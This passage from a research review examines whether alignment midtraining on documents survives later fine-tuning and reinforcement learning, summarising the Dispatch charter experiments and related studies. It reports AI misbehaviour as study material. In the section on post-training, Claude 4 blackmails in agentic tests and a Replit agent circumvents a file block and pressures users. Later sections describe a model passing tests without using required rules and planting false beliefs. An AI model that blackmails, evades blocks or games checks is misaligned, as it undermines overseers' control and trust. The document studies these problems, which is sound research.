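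The fine-tuning that comes after training on the documents and before reinforcement learning could also matter. Kutasov and colleagues expected that training on a few of Claude's characteristics would bring out the whole character described in the documents. Even their general fine-tuning data contained some examples of safe behaviour that could do this. OpenAI's models had no such examples, so nothing in their later training connected the well-behaved AI systems in the documents with the assistant. OpenAI left out safety training to get a clean measurement, but this may have removed something necessary for the documents to have an effect.

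Real networks don't always match the ideal mixture model, in which training on algebra would leave the documents' effect untouched. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) midtrained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter even when a cheaper choice is available. They then trained it on cases where the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the training favoured neither motive. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed the charter 34 points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. With written reasoning, the model started with a moderate advantage, which reinforcement learning reduced slightly. Rewards can therefore weaken the documents' effect without opposing it, at least in this artificial task. In OpenAI's case, however, reinforcement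 learning on mathematics and code raised the scores on six of the seven chat tests, so it did not generally make the models behave worse.

Details of the training settings might also explain why the two laboratories' results differ. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, found that the special-mode documents described earlier worked in a model with 120 billion parameters but not reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion. Given this variation within one family, a difference between two companies' models isn't very surprising.

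No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations. A useful one would train separate copies of one base model on each company's documents and on a matching amount of neutral text. Each copy would then go through two kinds of reinforcement learning, one rewarding correct answers and the other harmlessness, before taking both companies' tests. If Anthropic's documents kept their effect under both rewards, their content would probably explain the result. If neither company's documents kept their effect when the reward was for correct answers, Anthropic's result would probably depend on its choice of reward.

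### Whether post-training outweighs pretraining

The AI Futures Project argued in 2025 that pretraining is "a minority influence" on a model's alignment. It divides post-training into training that teaches values by rewarding answers that fit them, and training that rewards success at difficult tasks in areas like mathematics, coding and web browsing. It credits the values training for Claude's seeming to share its developer's interest in altruism and animal rights, an interest that is absent from most internet text. It expects the task training to matter increasingly, because it thinks solving hard problems encourages a drive to succeed and to gain power. As an early sign, it cites a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate script to get around the block and then tried to persuade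 users to make the change.

The argument also relies on reasoning training's share of compute. The AI Futures Project expected this share to grow from between 1 and 10 per cent to about half by 2026, and assumed that a larger share would mean more influence over values. It acknowledges that it knows of no formal argument for this link. The poisoning experiments are a reason to doubt the link, because a tiny share of the text had a large effect.

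OpenAI's results support the main claim. On questions unlike the documents, reinforcement learning changed behaviour more than the documents did, and on agent tests the documents made no overall difference. But the results don't fit the AI Futures Project's prediction about what training on difficult tasks does to a model. Scores rose on six of the seven chat tests, although nothing in the training rewarded good conduct. The exception was blackmail, where a model pursues its assigned goal against the people in charge of it. This test is closest to what the project fears, so its prediction may still hold for agents under pressure, even if it fails for ordinary conversation.

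Anthropic's experiments are harder to reconcile with the claim. The AI Futures Project used Claude 4 as its example of a model that behaves as it was post-trained to, but Claude 4 also resorted to blackmail in a kind of situation that its safety training had largely left out. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the cause, post-training dominates in the situations it covers and the pretraining prior matters in the rest. The phrase "minority influence" suggests an average over all situations, which would then be a poor guide to rare and dangerous ones.

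On the other hand, Anthropic's most efficient remedy was a form of post-training. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. Average misbehaviour across three scenarios, including blackmail, fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though the assistant never faced temptation itself in the training conversations. Training on the documents took about a hundred times as much text, and the blackmail rate was still 19 per cent afterwards. The comparison is rough because the starting models and tests differed, but it suggests that a developer with a limited budget should improve the fine-tuning data first.

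We can't tell from Anthropic's released models whether the effect survives reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test. But the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios, and from Opus 4.5 onwards it changed the documents, the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did. Post-training had outweighed the prior on the test without giving the model a general disposition to behave well.

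## Stress tests with small amounts of conflicting training

In OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments, later training either had little to do with the subject of the documents or rewarded the same good behaviour. In September 2026, Baines and colleagues, mainly at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, instead used examples that favour the opposite behaviour. Their models had up to 110 billion parameters, and they used up to 1 billion tokens of documents.

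### An invented shipping office

Their main task, Dispatch, is the charter task described earlier. The model picks a crew for each trading run, and the charter sets the rules for sharing out the work. A crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three runs that week and has any speciality the run requires. Among the qualified crews, the run goes to the one with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties. The charter doesn't mention money, but the competing rule is to pick the cheapest crew.

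The researchers can make the two rules agree or conflict by changing the prices. In one of their examples, a run needs three sailors for five days, and only one crew, Kest, has enough skill. Kest charges a fixed fee of 40 coins, 20 per sailor per day and a supplement of 65, for a total of 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, charges 510. Both rules choose Kest, so the example doesn't distinguish between the dispatcher's possible motives. If Uvara's fixed fee fell from 235 coins to 100, its total would be 375 and the rules would conflict.

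Training has three stages.

1. In midtraining, a base model reads machine-written memos, audits and similar documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, or about ones who minimise cost. Ordinary text makes up half of the mixture. A control model reads only ordinary text.
2. In instruction tuning, about 100 million tokens of Olmo 3's chat data turn the model into an ordinary assistant.
3. In the last stage, the model trains on 8,192 dispatch problems, each with the chosen crew and usually no explanation. Either all the examples are ambiguous, or 164 of them (2 per cent) follow the rule that competes with the one in the model's documents.

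The test uses new problems on which the two rules conflict.

### What 164 examples changed

The table gives results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, after 190 million tokens of documents. Each cell shows how often the model chose the charter's crew, then how often it chose the cheapest.

| Last stage of training | Charter documents | Cost documents | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples ambiguous | 90%, 7% | 5%, 92% | 37%, 55% |
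| 164 examples favour the cheapest crew | 13%, 82% | No conflict | 5%, 92% |
| 164 examples favour the charter | No conflict | 38%, 46% | 77%, 9% |

When all the examples were ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's choices. The charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the cost model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples with conflicting ones cut these figures to 13 and 46 per cent. The odds formula for hidden sources predicts this result, because the other 8,028 examples fit both rules and so did nothing to offset the 164.

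The conflicting examples weakened the effect of the documents but did not erase it, judging by the figures Baines and colleagues report. They write that the examples erased the effect and reversed both models' preferences, but the cost model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew, while the control rarely chose the cheapest after the same training. The cost documents had raised the odds of choosing the cheapest crew about 12-fold compared with the control, and the ratio was still about 10 after the conflicting examples. The charter documents' advantage in odds fell much further, from about 19-fold to 3-fold.

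Adding more charter documents barely helped. Even after 1 billion tokens of them, the model followed the charter only 17 per cent of the time once it had trained on the conflicting examples. In a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the rate fell from 75 to 5 per cent, below the control's 10 per cent. The documents had no effect on the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

Training on conflicting examples also made the model more sensitive to price. In the main test, the charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest crew on average. A model trained only on ambiguous examples kept choosing the charter's crew as the researchers raised this premium. After training on the conflicting examples, it chose that crew much less often when the premium was high.

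The conflicting examples had a large advantage over the documents because they had exactly the same form as the test. The experiment compares direct demonstrations of a choice with memos about it. It doesn't show how 164 examples of, say, cheating on programming tasks would affect a dispatcher's respect for the charter. That question matters more to a developer who hopes midtraining will cover the gaps in post-training.

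Dispatch is also a toy setting. An invented charter avoids interference from what the model already knows, but a real value such as honesty could be harder to dislodge because so much other text supports it. In most conditions, the researchers trained only one model. The collapse is unlikely to be due to chance, since it appeared at three model sizes, but a second training run could easily change a small gap such as the one between 13 and 5 per cent.

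### A replication with realistic temptations

Baines and colleagues also repeated an experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which is closer to real alignment work. In the original, a model is trained on documents about a specification of its values, then on about 10,000 example answers that fit the specification. It is then tested in agentic scenarios like those in which Claude 4 resorted to blackmail. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the example answers with ones that opposed the specification. The next table shows how often a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model misbehaved.

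| Share of opposing answers | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

The documents still halved misbehaviour when 2 per cent of the answers opposed them. At 20 per cent, the model trained on the documents misbehaved 67 per cent of the time, the same rate as before any of this training. A Qwen3 model returned to its original rate only when 80 per cent of the answers opposed the documents. The original paper reported more resistance to opposing answers, but its curve began at about 50 per cent misbehaviour, which left little room for the rate to rise. The same paper elsewhere gives 5 per cent for that starting condition.

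Another part of the replication tested whether documents change what a model learns from later examples, or only add an effect of their own. The documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and some models then had fine-tuning that favoured cream cheese. If T measures how strongly a model favours affordability or America, the documents have changed the lesson of the fine-tuning only if

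T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Across six models and two traits, this quantity was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. No model showed a large effect for both traits. Documents can therefore shape how a model generalises from later examples, but on this evidence they do so unreliably.

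### Rules that fine-tuning left out

A further experiment tested midtraining when the fine-tuning data was incomplete rather than conflicting. The charter has seven rules that can determine the choice of crew. Every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but two of the seven rules never affected the answer. Both the charter model and the control learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On problems that depended on the two undemonstrated rules, charter documents raised the success rate from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model. Developers want this kind of generalisation from midtraining, but even the largest model got nearly half of these problems wrong.

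Some of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions, the gain shrank in both models. They also removed the worked examples of every rule from a 12-billion-parameter model's documents and then fine-tuned it on ambiguous examples. The model followed the charter 37 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent when the documents included worked examples and 22 per cent for the control. Removing worked examples of the cost rule made almost no difference (79 against 81 per cent). Comparing prices is much simpler than applying the charter, so worked examples may mainly teach a model how to apply a complicated rule rather than strengthen its motive for following it.

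The second setting was an invented programming language, Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and "and" becomes "AND". Fine-tuning demonstrated four of the language's unusual rules and omitted four others that the documents had described. The table shows how often models used the omitted rules when a problem called for them.

| Model and amount of Python 4 text | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
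|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, 22 million tokens | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B, 56 million tokens | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 200 million tokens | 75% | 68% | 50% |

After fine-tuning, the models used the demonstrated rules more and the omitted rules less, even though no example contradicted the omitted rules. Baines and colleagues found this drop surprising. It may have happened because the examples depart from ordinary Python in only four ways, which is weak evidence that the language has no other unusual rules. The documents still had a large effect in GLM-4.5-Air, since control models almost never used the omitted rules.

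A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning on Python 4 increased its use of the omitted rules to only about 20 per cent, compared with over 70 per cent for the demonstrated rules. Its programs still passed more and more tests, even on problems designed around the omitted rules, because it found ways to avoid using those rules. A developer who checked only whether the code worked would have concluded that the model had learned the whole language.

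### Compassion for animals after unrelated training

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested a real value against unrelated training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,700 documents, many of which included the claim that helpful, honest AI systems naturally develop empathy for animals, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then tested both copies on 26 questions, such as how a city should relocate a colony of foxes. A judging model checked, among other things, whether each answer considered the animals' interests.

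| Unrelated examples afterwards | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh conclude in their abstract that the documents' advantage disappears after 5,000 unrelated examples, but they write elsewhere that the gain in compassion survives conventional fine-tuning. The first claim compares the model trained on animal documents with one trained on questions and answers. The documents lost their advantage partly because the question-and-answer model gained 11 points from the unrelated examples. The second claim compares the document model with a control trained on documents about urban density. After 5,000 unrelated examples, the document model scored 55.7 per cent and the control scored 44.8. The animal documents therefore still had an effect, but it was no larger than that of the questions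 and answers.

The paper gives no score for the urban-density model before the unrelated training, so it is hard to tell how much of the original effect this 11-point gap represents. The score also partly reflects skill at answering questions, since general fine-tuning alone raised a base model's score from about 10 per cent to between 17 and 20 per cent. Much of the documents' early lead may be due to volume, because they supplied 5.12 million relevant tokens, 27 times as many as the answers. Some of the paper's comparisons also rely on a single training run per condition.

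In *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect of documents survived far more post-training than this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because they added documents to a model that was already instruction-tuned, whereas Tice and colleagues started from base models.

### Reciting a rule without following it

The conflicting examples in Dispatch changed what the model did but hardly changed what it said. Baines and colleagues questioned two versions of the largest charter model, one that followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and one that followed it 13 per cent of the time. Both did about equally well on a 98-question quiz about the charter, and both could list its rules when asked how they would pick a crew. They were also about equally likely to favour following a rule over making money in other situations. A developer could not have learned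 from these conversations that one version usually broke the charter.

After reinforcement learning on ambiguous problems, which weakened the documents' effect, the model's written reasoning often worked through the charter's criteria, sometimes in phrases that occurred only in the documents, but it then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Giving the 27-billion-parameter model the full list of rules made a significant difference, while telling it to follow the charter by name did not, which hints that it had forgotten some of them.

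In Dispatch, a model's recall of its principles stayed the same while its behaviour reversed. This limits what developers can conclude from recall. Kutasov and colleagues took better recall of Claude's constitution as one sign that a model had partly internalised it, but a developer would also need to measure behaviour again after every later stage of training.

A model can also act on a claim that it rejects when questioned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, mixed with as many web pages, and repeated this for 24 claims. They measured how deeply each model believed its claim in three ways:

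- whether it used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven after learning a false baking temperature
- whether it kept to the claim under challenge, including a four-turn debate with another model
- whether its internal numbers represented the claim in the same way as true statements

Plausible claims usually passed all three tests, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile. One model was trained on documents stating that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A quiz would have underestimated how much the documents had changed this model's behaviour, just as it overestimated the dispatcher's adherence to the charter.

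Training on documents also had a deeper effect than prompting. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim in the prompt, the model used it in ordinary tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat facts in the prompt as true. This worked better than prompting alone, but the models still abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily in long arguments than beliefs learned from documents. Arguing with a model doesn't change its parameters, however, so a belief that survives four rounds of debate could still be lost after training on a few hundred conflicting examples.

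The wording of the documents can matter too. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), which Baines and colleagues cite, reports that models can fail to learn negations in their training text. If so, a document saying that dispatchers never choose by price might mostly strengthen the association between dispatchers and price. The Dispatch documents mostly avoid this risk because the researchers designed each set to describe its own rule without naming and rejecting the other set's rule.

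### Giving bad examples another explanation

Geodesic's special-mode documents necessarily carry that risk, because they describe AI systems that misbehave, though only in that mode. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of these documents. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing dangerous medical, financial or sporting advice, with a system prompt that placed the model in the special mode.

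Without that prompt, the model gave harmful advice 21 per cent of the time. A model with the same fine-tuning and prompts but no documents did so 49 per cent of the time. On six broader tests of misalignment, the averages were 17 and 41 per cent. The documents didn't block everything the model learned from the conversations. When the answers in the conversations were in German, for instance, the model still tended to answer in German outside the special mode.

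In Dispatch, 164 examples overrode most of the charter documents' effect, whereas here the documents more than halved the effect of over 18,000 harmful conversations. This may be because only the cost rule fits the conflicting choices in Dispatch, while every harmful answer here came with a label that the documents had already explained. The model could therefore learn to associate the behaviour with the special mode instead of with AI assistants in general.

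The protection was incomplete, because prompts resembling those used in the harmful fine-tuning brought back some of the misalignment even without the label. Ordinary inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, suppressed harmful advice better and did about as well on the broader tests. Both methods require the developer to mark the bad examples during training. A developer who doesn't know which 2 per cent of a dataset is harmful would have to mark all of it, and then rely on only the useful behaviour carrying over to ordinary use.
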